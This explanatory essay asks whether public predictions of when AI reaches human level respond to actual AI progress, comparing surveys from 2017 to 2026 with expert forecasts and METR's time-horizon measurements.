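# When public predictions about AI timelines track real progress

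## What it means for a public forecast to track AI progress

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers and professional forecasters publish these forecasts, and pollsters have asked the public for theirs since at least 2017. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza point out in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) that regulation gets harder if experts see serious risks in systems that the public expects only much later, or the other way round. They add that people's timelines can affect what they study, where they invest and which technologies they adopt.

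A forecast date means little unless the reader knows what event it predicts. Many surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but their definitions differ. In *High-level machine intelligence*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, reports asking 2,000 Americans in 2018 about machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition in its survey of 2,778 AI researchers: unaided machines that do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

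Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental work, but the literature contains dozens of non-equivalent definitions, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). One of the more exact definitions, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), requires AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. When a research team said in 2023 that it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely agreed with the team about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as a sign of AGI.

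Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings about a change comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser acknowledges in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that Karnofsky's organisation, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, later found that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it.

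These differences change the answers considerably. Among American adults who expected such systems at all, the median guess in 2023 was two years for AGI but five for "human-level AI", according to Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary*. Specialists' answers also vary with the wording. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that they would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is presumably a set of tasks. Answers also depended on the form of the question. Respondents who gave the chance of HLMI by a set year put the even-odds point 34 years away, while those who gave the year for a set chance put it 17 years away. A change between two polls is therefore evidence that people changed their minds only if the question stayed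 the same.

### The three-route argument

According to one argument, most public timelines carry no information about AI progress. A date for human-level AI is in effect a claim about how far machines still have to go and how fast they are progressing. A person can judge whether machines could ever match humans from general convictions about minds and machines, but needs facts to estimate the year. Fors Connolly and colleagues similarly assumed that knowledge of AI should affect people's views of when the changes will come more than their views of whether they will.

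A person's predicted date can depend on AI progress only if work in the laboratories somehow influences that person. According to this argument, it can influence someone outside the field in only three ways. They may follow the research by reading papers or watching scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems). They may understand the blockers, the technical obstacles that supposedly stand between present AI and the stated level, and notice when one is overcome. Or they may react to a release, when a new model is publicly announced or made available.

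The standard example of a release is GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper posted on 28 May 2020. It was a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user supplies, and was more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. Gwern recalls in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that most readers of the paper were unimpressed. But within half a year, samples of the model's writing had been astonishing people for months.

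Few people follow AI research, and fewer can judge the obstacles to further progress. Releases that make the news are infrequent, and outsiders have trouble telling how much progress each one represents. If this is right, most people would hold the same timeline today even if AI had advanced half as fast or twice as fast.

In this form, the argument requires the list of three routes to be complete and each route to be rare or unreliable. It does not require the public to be wrong or the experts to be right. Completeness is the easier premise to attack, because a person can also borrow a date from somebody better informed. A defender can correctly reply that borrowing only passes on what somebody else learned by one of the three routes. Even so, borrowing would make the number of informed people a poor guide to the number of informed forecasts.

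Some forecasters have described their own case in similar terms. In March 2023, Chris_Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, reported how close the predicted AGI dates had come on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. An anonymous commenter responded to a common complaint about such revisions, that people should have seen GPT-4 coming because insiders had known for three years what these models could do. The commenter replied that "for most of us, it was the public release" that brought the news, only a few months earlier. One comment on a specialist forum is weak evidence about the public, but if even that forum's readers had to wait for a release, the other two routes probably worked no better for people elsewhere.

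### Accuracy and tracking

A clock that stopped at four is right at four, but nobody can learn the time from it because its hands would point to four at any hour. A clock that is always an hour fast is never right, but anyone who knows the error can tell the time by it.

A forecast is accurate if it comes close to what happens. It tracks progress if it would have been different had progress been different. In GovAI's 2018 poll, the median American gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. AI researchers at the time, answering a stricter question, gave a 50% chance by 2061. The public's forecast may well turn out to be more accurate, but that would leave open whether respondents had picked up anything about the state of AI or had simply named a year that felt near.

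Praise for forecasters is also usually about accuracy. Alexander opens *Through a Glass Darkly* by joking that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts whom a 2016 survey asked to predict it. A good score on one occasion can come from either knowledge or luck.

To know whether a forecast tracks AI progress, we would need to know what it would have been if AI had advanced faster or slower than it did. Nobody can observe that, but pollsters can ask again later, and how the predicted date changes between polls gives some indication of what the forecast depends on.

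### The drift test

A well-informed expected date should not drift predictably. If a person says 2040 today and is certain to say 2041 next year, they already have whatever reason there is for saying 2041 and should say it now. More exactly, let D(t) be the expected date given everything the person knows at time t. The average of D(t+1), taken over all the things the person might learn in between, must equal D(t). Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, and a comment on *Is Metaculus slow to update* derives the same property for probabilities. The date should therefore change only when the person learns something they could not have counted on beforehand.

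Someone might always say that human-level AI is ten years away. In 2018 they would predict 2028, and in 2026 they would predict 2036. The date would slip eight years in eight years, even if all AI research had stopped in 2019. Anyone who knew this habit could have predicted the 2026 answer in 2018. As with the stopped clock, one of the answers may even prove exactly right, if human-level AI arrives ten years after it was given.

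A forecast that keeps moving in the same direction comes close to failing the test, but it may still pass, because the rule constrains only the average move. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) shows that a sensible forecast can move in the same direction most of the time if the rare moves the other way are larger. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. Favourable evidence raises the figure to 63%, and unfavourable evidence, which is more surprising, cuts it to 54%. If favourable evidence turns up two times in three, the average is still 60%, but the forecast rises more often than it falls.

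Forecast dates are more prone than most quantities to slip repeatedly, even when the forecaster updates correctly. A forecaster who thinks each year brings a one-in-ten chance of human-level AI expects to wait ten years. In 2018 the expected date is 2028. If AI arrives in 2019, the date moves nine years earlier. If it does not, the expected wait is still ten years and the date slips to 2029. The average change is 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × (+1), which is zero, so the forecaster passes the formal test while saying "ten years" every year until AI arrives. The chance of eight slips in a row is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* includes the more general caution that some reasonable beliefs about the date of AI look the same after time has passed.

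So steady slippage doesn't prove that a forecaster is irrational, but it is still good evidence that the forecast doesn't track progress. The one-in-ten forecaster updates only on whether AI has arrived, so GPT-3 doesn't change the forecast. That is a defensible way to forecast for someone who has no other information, but the resulting forecast is uninformed.

A small change makes the same kind of reasoning respond to AI progress. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes researcher Tom Davidson's method, which treats the absence of AGI so far as a run of failed trials. Counting one trial per calendar year from the 1956 Dartmouth Conference gives 65 failures by 2021, with the passing of time as the only input. Davidson also considers counting a trial each time the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system grows by 1%. The faster that amount grows, the more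 often trials occur and the earlier a forecaster using this version would expect AGI.

One can test whether a series of forecasts tracks AI progress by comparing it with the passage of time and the record of events. If the passage of time alone predicts every change in the forecast date, there is no evidence of tracking. Any other changes should coincide with something the forecasters could have learned.

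Old predictions track AI progress rather badly. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that both experts and non-experts most often place AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Using a later version of the same collection of public statements, AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the number of years it looked ahead. Predictions from before and after 2000 were distributed very similarly, although the six from before 1980 all looked less far ahead than the overall median of 30 years. AI Impacts takes the similarity as some evidence that people were not using information about their surroundings, which had changed over those decades.

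It rejects Armstrong and Sotala's stronger inference that current predictions are probably as flawed as failed past predictions because the two look alike. The predictions known to have failed by now are disproportionately short-term, since a 50-year forecast has not had time to fail.

In the researchers' surveys, by contrast, the even-odds date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, and then to 2047 a year later, according to Grace and colleagues. The date barely changed over the first six years, so it passes the test for drift, but GPT-3 came out in that period and it is unclear why it had so little effect. The 13-year shift followed the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which is consistent with the forecast responding to progress. Yet the expected dates for 32 narrower tasks covered by both the 2022 and 2023 surveys came forward by only one year on average,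 so the researchers' view of the distant goal changed far more than their view of the steps towards it.

Metaculus's AGI forecasts can be read as a steady trend or as a single revision. Under Chris_Leong's post, one commenter fitted a straight line to the forecasts and found that the predicted date came 5.5 years nearer per calendar year. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards gave a rate of 16 years per year and, when extended, put AGI on 31 October 2023. Another commenter saw in the same data one steep revision in early 2022 and little movement afterwards. The first reading implies that the forecasters were drifting and should have made a large revision sooner, while the second implies that they responded once to some development. Gwern, another commenter, could not name an event that matched the apparent turning point in December 2021.

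Another caution for all of these series is that the rule holds for the mean date, whereas surveys mostly report the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. That year can drift somewhat even for a perfect forecaster. Lewis adds that it takes a track record over many questions to tell sluggishness from ordinary skew. Nobody has such a record for the arrival of human-level AI, because it can happen only once.

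### What any route has to deliver

A route can inform someone's timeline only if the information reaches the person, the information would differ depending on whether progress is fast or slow, and the person changes the forecast by about the right amount. The later sections judge each route by these three requirements.

Reach is the share of the public that a route informs, and it is in principle the easiest to measure. A commenter on Chris_Leong's post wondered whether the new Metaculus dates might be the long-awaited alarm about AGI, but conceded that most governments do not know Metaculus exists.

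Much of what the public hears about AI would be said however fast the field was moving. If newspapers would run the headline "AI is advancing at astonishing speed" as readily in a slow decade as in a fast one, the headline doesn't help readers tell which kind of decade they are in. An anonymous commenter made this complaint in 2023, recalling that news about AGI had once sounded as breathless as cryptocurrency scams, and that only direct access let ordinary people see that GPT-4 worked, unlike IBM's Watson. But a published benchmark result can also show the difference, though only to readers who know what the benchmark measures.

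Public opinion can also move without people learning anything. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and that people leave the building because the alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. A famous release could change survey answers in the same way, by making it acceptable to predict a near date. The poll would shift at the time of the release and appear to track progress, but the shift would be little evidence of what respondents had understood.

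The change can be too large or too small. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters tend to overreact to recent information. People may also hardly react. In one experiment, Americans were told that job-threatening AI would come in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and those given 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

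How much a forecast should change depends on what the forecaster knew before. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster describes learning from using ChatGPT and other language models that a supposed barrier was no harder than problems on which such models were already making good progress. The forecaster attributed the change in timelines to "my own prior state of ignorance" and not to major new capabilities in GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. A specialist who already knew this would have had no reason to update. For the same reason, a large shift in public timelines after a release may be a sound response to several years of progress that most people had missed.

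## What members of the public have predicted since 2017

The polls taken since 2017 do not form a series because they differ in country, question wording and recruitment method. Their median answers range from 2026 to never.

### 2017 and 2018

In early 2017 an AI program called Libratus beat some of the world's top poker players. The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news, invited readers to take a survey at the end of an article about the match, and 548 did. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) compared their answers with those of 200 authors from leading AI conferences and 101 robotics specialists.

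Everyone first judged which of 70 occupations machines might take over within two decades. The next questions were about HLMI, which Walsh defined as a computer that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents chose the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing from a list of dates between 2025 and 2100, "after 2100" and "never". The median reader gave 2026 for a 10% chance, 2039 for 50% and 2060 for 90%. The median AI expert gave 2035, 2061 and 2109, and the robotics specialists' dates were similar.

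These readers were not very representative of the public. Some 85% had a university degree, and 40% reported an income of $100,000 or more. All of them had come from an article about a machine beating people at something new, which may have inclined them towards early dates. Respondents who expected HLMI later usually judged fewer occupations to be at risk, so the dates seem to reflect a general view of how quickly machines will take over human work. This doesn't show whether that view drew on any knowledge of AI.

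In July 2017 GovAI ran a two-day pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. GovAI asked respondents about "human-level AI", meaning computer systems that can "operate with the intelligence of an average human being". The median respondent gave such systems a 44% chance of existing by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067.

For its main survey of 2,000 Americans in 2018, GovAI switched to the definition of HLMI that mentions almost all economically relevant tasks. Respondents' median estimates of the chance of HLMI were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. GovAI also fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2026. Respondents disagreed widely about 2028, with a quarter giving a chance of 30% or less and another quarter giving 70% or more.

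The sample included 195 people with a degree in computer science or engineering. If technical training helped people learn how AI was progressing, this group's forecasts should have been closer to those of AI researchers, but they were only slightly closer. For 2028 the median was 50% among people with such degrees and 54% among everyone else, and both groups gave 70% for 2038. The two groups differed greatly only for 2068, when the median was 73% among people with such degrees and 88% among everyone else.

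The averages suggest that the graduates differed from everyone else mainly over whether HLMI would come within 50 years at all, although GovAI describes their timeline as somewhat longer. The graduates gave HLMI an average probability of 48% by 2028 and 69% by 2068, so about 70% of the probability they gave to the next 50 years fell in the first ten, compared with 68% for everyone else. People with engineering degrees don't necessarily follow AI research, so this is weak evidence about people who do.

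### Britain in 2023 and Sweden in 2024

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports an online poll of 2,003 British adults that the research firm Public First ran from 8 to 14 March 2023, a little over three months after ChatGPT launched. About a third of respondents had already used ChatGPT. The median respondent expected human-level AGI between 2030 and 2039, but 21% thought somebody had already built it.

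People probably gave different dates partly because they had different events in mind. When Public First asked what would show that an AI had matched human intelligence, 49% chose feeling emotions, 46% chose holding a conversation and 37% chose discovering a new scientific idea. Someone thinking of conversation could reasonably have answered in March 2023 that AI had already matched human intelligence, while someone thinking of emotions might have no reason to change their date even if AI improved on every benchmark.

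The poll also gives some idea of what respondents knew about existing AI. Only 66% ticked chess as something AI could do at a human level, about a quarter of a century after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Dupont and colleagues warn that people tend to tick too few boxes in lists like this, so the true figure is probably higher. When asked about the speed of AI development, 38% said it was faster than they had expected, 41% about what they had expected and 8% slower. The 38% had a reason to bring their predicted dates forward, but the poll did not record their earlier predictions.

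Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 responded, online or on paper. The researchers asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans. Of those who answered, 71.6% said it would not. About 13% expected such machines within ten years, 10% in 11 to 20 years and 5% later.

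The paper's abstract puts AGI more than 20 years away, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Among the 28% who expected such machines at all, the median answer was 11 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. For the whole sample, the median answer was "never". Both are fair summaries. The question allowed only "will" or "will not", so a person who saw a 40% chance of such machines would probably have chosen "will not" and been counted as answering "never". In GovAI's poll, the same person could have written 40%.

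Fors Connolly and colleagues also suspect that their wording made people more sceptical. They asked about jobs, and questions worded that way also drew much later dates from AI researchers.

More of the Swedish respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines to match people at every job (28.4%). Someone could consistently expect the first without the second, since a superintelligence might still be bad at some jobs, such as plumbing, but it seems unlikely that many respondents had this in mind.

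How much people said they knew about AI was also only weakly related to the dates they predicted. Among people who expected machines to match humans at all jobs, the correlation between self-rated knowledge and the predicted date was 0.02. For uncontrollable superintelligence it was 0.14, with people who rated their knowledge higher giving slightly later dates. This is roughly the reverse of what Fors Connolly and colleagues had assumed. People who rated their knowledge highly were, however, less likely to doubt that AI would change much at all. Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, so these results don't rule out a small group of well-informed respondents.

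### Paid panels in 2025 and 2026

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same people questions about AI roughly every month in a project called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds. The respondents were 339 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the American public.

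Most of the questions concern quantities that people can check later. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. For AI's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the expert median was 75% and the public median was 50%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's forecasts implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%.

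One LEAP question is especially useful here because the institute has asked it twice. It uses forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Respondents estimate how likely AI is to reach each level by 2040.

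*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the repeat. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level among the public rose by 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25. It rose by 0.20 among experts, from 7.86 to 8.06, and by 0.39 among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89.

The public moved in the same direction as the experts but only about a third as far, and less than a fifth as far as the superforecasters. The predictions were of a level of impact rather than a date, but people who come to expect human-level AI sooner should usually expect it to have done more by 2040. An increase as small as 0.07 could easily be noise.

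The public barely revised its forecasts over those nine months. Its members had started with the lowest forecast of the three groups, so it is hard to believe that they revised little because they had already expected more of what happened than the experts had. They had also had the chance to answer questions about AI for months, with definitions and past data provided, so they had probably seen more facts about AI than most Americans.

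For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 401 members of the public about AI progress in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The survey described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks.

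On average, the public gave the slow scenario a 40.8% chance, the moderate scenario 41.0% and the rapid scenario 18.1%. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. On this question, the public considered rapid progress more likely than either group did, but it also considered slow progress slightly more likely than the economists did.

The public's economic forecasts were close to the economists' in the near term. The median member of the public expected the American economy to grow by 2.4% a year up to 2030, and the economists expected 2.5%. If AI progressed rapidly, the public expected 3.5% and the economists 3.3%. The two groups differed more about growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, which the public put at 4.5% and the economists at 3.5%.

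Members of the public received $30 or $40 for completing the survey, which took eight hours on average. Few people would agree to those terms, and Karger and colleagues caution that the figures describe the people they recruited, not the public as a whole.

### Have the public and the experts changed places?

In 2018 the public expected HLMI decades before the experts did. In LEAP the public expects slower progress than the experts on most questions. The polls that asked for something like a date don't show the public's dates moving steadily in either direction, so these two results are not enough to conclude that the public has become more sceptical and the experts less so.

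| Survey | Asked in | Event | Middle answer | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh | Early 2017 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 2039 | 22 |
| GovAI, pilot | July 2017 | Computers have the intelligence of an average human | About 2030 (interpolated) | 13 |
| GovAI, main survey | 2018 | Machines beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | 2026 (average curve) | 8 |
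| Dupont and colleagues | March 2023 | Human-level AGI | 2030–2039 | 7–16 |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | 2024 | Machines do all types of jobs as well as humans | Never; 2035–2039 among those who expect it | 11–15 among those who expect it |

Differences in definition could explain part of the original gap. GovAI compared the 2026 date from its public survey with the 2061 date from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers that defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more strictly. GovAI doubts that the definitions explain the gap, partly because 35 years seems too large a difference to result from wording. That reason is weaker now, because Grace and colleagues have since got dates 69 years apart from one pool of researchers, depending on whether they asked about tasks or occupations.

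GovAI's other reason is its 2017 pilot, which it says used the researchers' definition. But the wording it quotes refers to the intelligence of an average human being, which is a lower standard than the researchers' one of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pilot therefore doesn't show how the public would have answered the researchers' question.

Walsh's survey is a better test because readers and experts answered the same question, and the readers still gave a date 22 years earlier. So the public probably expected HLMI sooner than most AI researchers did in 2017, though by how much is unclear. The gap also depends on which experts one picks. Walsh took the question from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013, whose largest group of respondents came from a conference on AGI. Their median was 2040, one year from that of Walsh's readers.

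The form of the question also affects the answers, in a way that is hard to predict. GovAI asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was by given years, while Walsh asked for the year by which it would reach a given probability. When Grace and colleagues tried both forms on AI researchers, fixed years produced later dates, but among non-specialists the survey with fixed years produced earlier ones. GovAI's respondents together gave a 50% chance by 2026, whereas the median reader in Walsh's survey, less than two years earlier, had given a 10% chance by that year.

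One possible explanation is that people who have no idea tend to answer "about fifty-fifty". If the first year a survey asks about is ten years away, such answers will put the 50% date about ten years away, regardless of what is happening in AI. Researchers may be more willing to answer 5% or 10% for a year they consider too early.

LEAP mostly compares public and expert forecasts of things other than when HLMI will arrive, such as working hours, self-driving taxis and benchmark scores. A person could expect HLMI within ten years and still think that employers will be slow to use it. LEAP's respondents also saw past figures, such as an estimate that AI assisted with 2% of working hours, which may have encouraged modest forecasts. GovAI's respondents saw no such figures. Expectations of slow adoption can't fully explain the public's modest forecasts, however, because the public also gave a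 later date than the experts (2037 against 2030) for AI reliably completing software tasks that take a person eight hours.

The institute recruited these members of the public mainly from people who had worked hard on its earlier projects, some of which lasted several weeks. It then sought out more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended at high school, and weighted the answers to match the American population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. This weighting cannot make up for a shortage of people who would rush through a survey. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each round.

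If careful respondents give more cautious forecasts, LEAP would make the public appear to expect slower progress than an ordinary poll would. Murphy and colleagues checked for something similar by comparing members who had been more and less accurate in other studies, and found that neither group systematically expected more progress. This is reassuring about differences within the panel, but it can't show how people who would never join such a panel would answer.

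Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario is the closest match to GovAI's question. It requires AI to surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks, which is, if anything, a little easier than GovAI's requirement that AI beat the median human at almost all of them, and its deadline is two years later. Yet the public gave the scenario an 18% chance, while GovAI's median respondent gave HLMI 54%. If we take these figures at face value, Americans became much more doubtful about HLMI during the years in which AI improved most.

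The form of the question is at least as likely an explanation. Karger and colleagues made people divide 100% among three scenarios, so even someone who split it evenly would have given the rapid one only 33%. Walsh's readers are a more suitable comparison because they also had to think about several levels of probability at once. A straight line between their 10% for 2026 and their 50% for 2039 gives about 22% for 2030, which is close to 18%.

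On that comparison, the forecasts of fairly attentive non-specialists have hardly changed in nine years, unlike those of experts. In 2017 the median AI expert expected the chance of HLMI to reach 10% only in 2035, but by 2025 LEAP's experts gave an average of 23% to a similar rapid scenario for 2030. This comparison is rough because it mixes medians with averages and the events are only similar. Still, it agrees with the answers to LEAP's repeated question, where the experts' forecasts changed much more than the public's. The most likely explanation for the reversal is that the experts' forecasts overtook the public's, which had stayed about the same.

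### The 2018 forecast at the end of 2026

GovAI's respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026. That year is almost over, and HLMI as GovAI defined it has not arrived. Machines can now answer the subtle common-sense questions that travel agents ask, which was GovAI's own example of a task, and they outperform the median person at much desk work. But the definition covers almost all economically relevant tasks, including nursing, plumbing and cleaning houses. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, because it left a 50% chance that HLMI would not arrive by 2026. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of arrival by 2028.

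The public's prediction of 2026 will have been closer than the researchers' 2061 if HLMI arrives before the midpoint in 2043. Researchers surveyed in 2023 predicted 2047, and if they are right, the earlier researchers will have been slightly closer than the public. Metaculus users, however, were predicting the first general AI system for 2031 when Fors Connolly and colleagues checked in April 2025. If HLMI arrived in 2031, the public would have been off by five years and the researchers by 30.

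Walsh concluded in 2017 that the public's expectations about the speed of AI progress needed dampening. Researchers have since moved their own predicted dates towards the public's. One might naturally infer that the public had noticed something the experts had missed.

There is little sign that the public foresaw later progress in AI. GovAI's survey came before GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so respondents could not have been reacting to them. People with computing degrees should have been better placed than most to notice any early signs of what was coming, but they gave HLMI a slightly lower chance than other respondents did. And if the public as a whole had known something about the prospects for 2026, two polls less than two years apart should not have produced a 10% chance in one and a 50% chance in the other.

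A simpler explanation is that many respondents resembled the person who always says "ten years". Nobody asked GovAI's question in 2008 with 2018 as the first date, so we can't know whether the median respondent would also have said 54% then. If so, the same forecast would look foolish or far-sighted depending only on the year in which it was made.

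## Following the research

Laboratories and independent testers publish measurements that would look different if AI progress were slower. People who follow the research therefore have plenty of information to base a prediction on, whereas always saying "ten years" requires none. Turning the measurements into a date takes several more steps, and well-informed people disagree about some of them.

### Scaling laws and benchmark scores

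A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, and it falls in a regular way as developers add computing power, data and model size. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, a team at OpenAI published curves in which the loss was roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89.

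Someone who knew the scaling curve and could guess what laboratories would spend could estimate the loss of a model not yet built. Predicting when AI will reach human level also requires knowing at what loss a model becomes able to debug a program or run a company, which the curve doesn't show. Scaling laws are therefore good evidence that more computing power will keep improving models, but poor evidence about when models will match people at a given job.

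Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but each covers a narrow range of difficulty. Scores stay near zero while the tasks are too hard, then climb quickly, then level off near the maximum, where they no longer separate better models from worse ones. Anyone who follows benchmarks has to keep switching to new ones, and there is no obvious way to convert scores from an old benchmark to a new one.

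### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of its software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success for a task of any length. The AI's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

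A model's chance of completing a task is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) relayed METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points make b about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would have about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

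The chance of success is an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take human professionals, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An AI with this time horizon also can't necessarily do everything an employee does in two hours. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained programming problems that a computer can mark, and METR compares its professionals to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project.

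### From a time horizon to a date

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. If a forecaster extrapolates this trend, the wait until the time horizon reaches a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed, log₂(target / present value).

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. We take a work week to be 40 hours and assume the figure is for 50% success, METR's usual headline measure.

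A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long as 40 hours, so the time horizon must double 5.64 times to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 20 months, which gives late July 2028. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes only 2.06 doublings, which gives July 2027.

When AI will be able to complete year-long tasks depends heavily on how quickly the length of tasks it can complete doubles. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If growth immediately returned to the long-run rate, AI would not be able to complete year-long tasks until February 2030.

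An error in the starting value matters much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis without treating the human completion times as exactly known. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months, such an error moves the forecast by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It changed more when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026: for the period since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131.

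Doubling the time a task takes a human may not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026) re-estimated this relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons thus overstates how much models improved. The extrapolation above starts well beyond 30 minutes, so this affects it only if difficulty also levels off somewhere among longer tasks.

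Public extrapolations of this kind have been both too high and too low. In January 2026 the longest time horizon was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up and forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's work week means 40 hours, the year is ending near the top of Cotra's range.

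In 2025, by contrast, progress was slower than some predictions. ryan_greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for time horizons of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours that month. A commenter under tdo's post noted that one curve from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress by the AI Futures Project, required an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter doubted that any model would reach that, and none did. The record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

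All these people changed their expectations when a new measurement came in, and they would presumably have changed them differently if the measurement had been different. Their predictions therefore tracked progress, even though their first forecasts were not especially accurate.

### Whether software tasks stand for other work

To predict when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster also has to decide how much progress on programming tasks indicates about progress in other fields. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. If that is right, AI will reach the same level later in fields where it now does worse, and the delay is easy to calculate.

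Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. According to Faisal, Naam put the 80% time horizon on real work at an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

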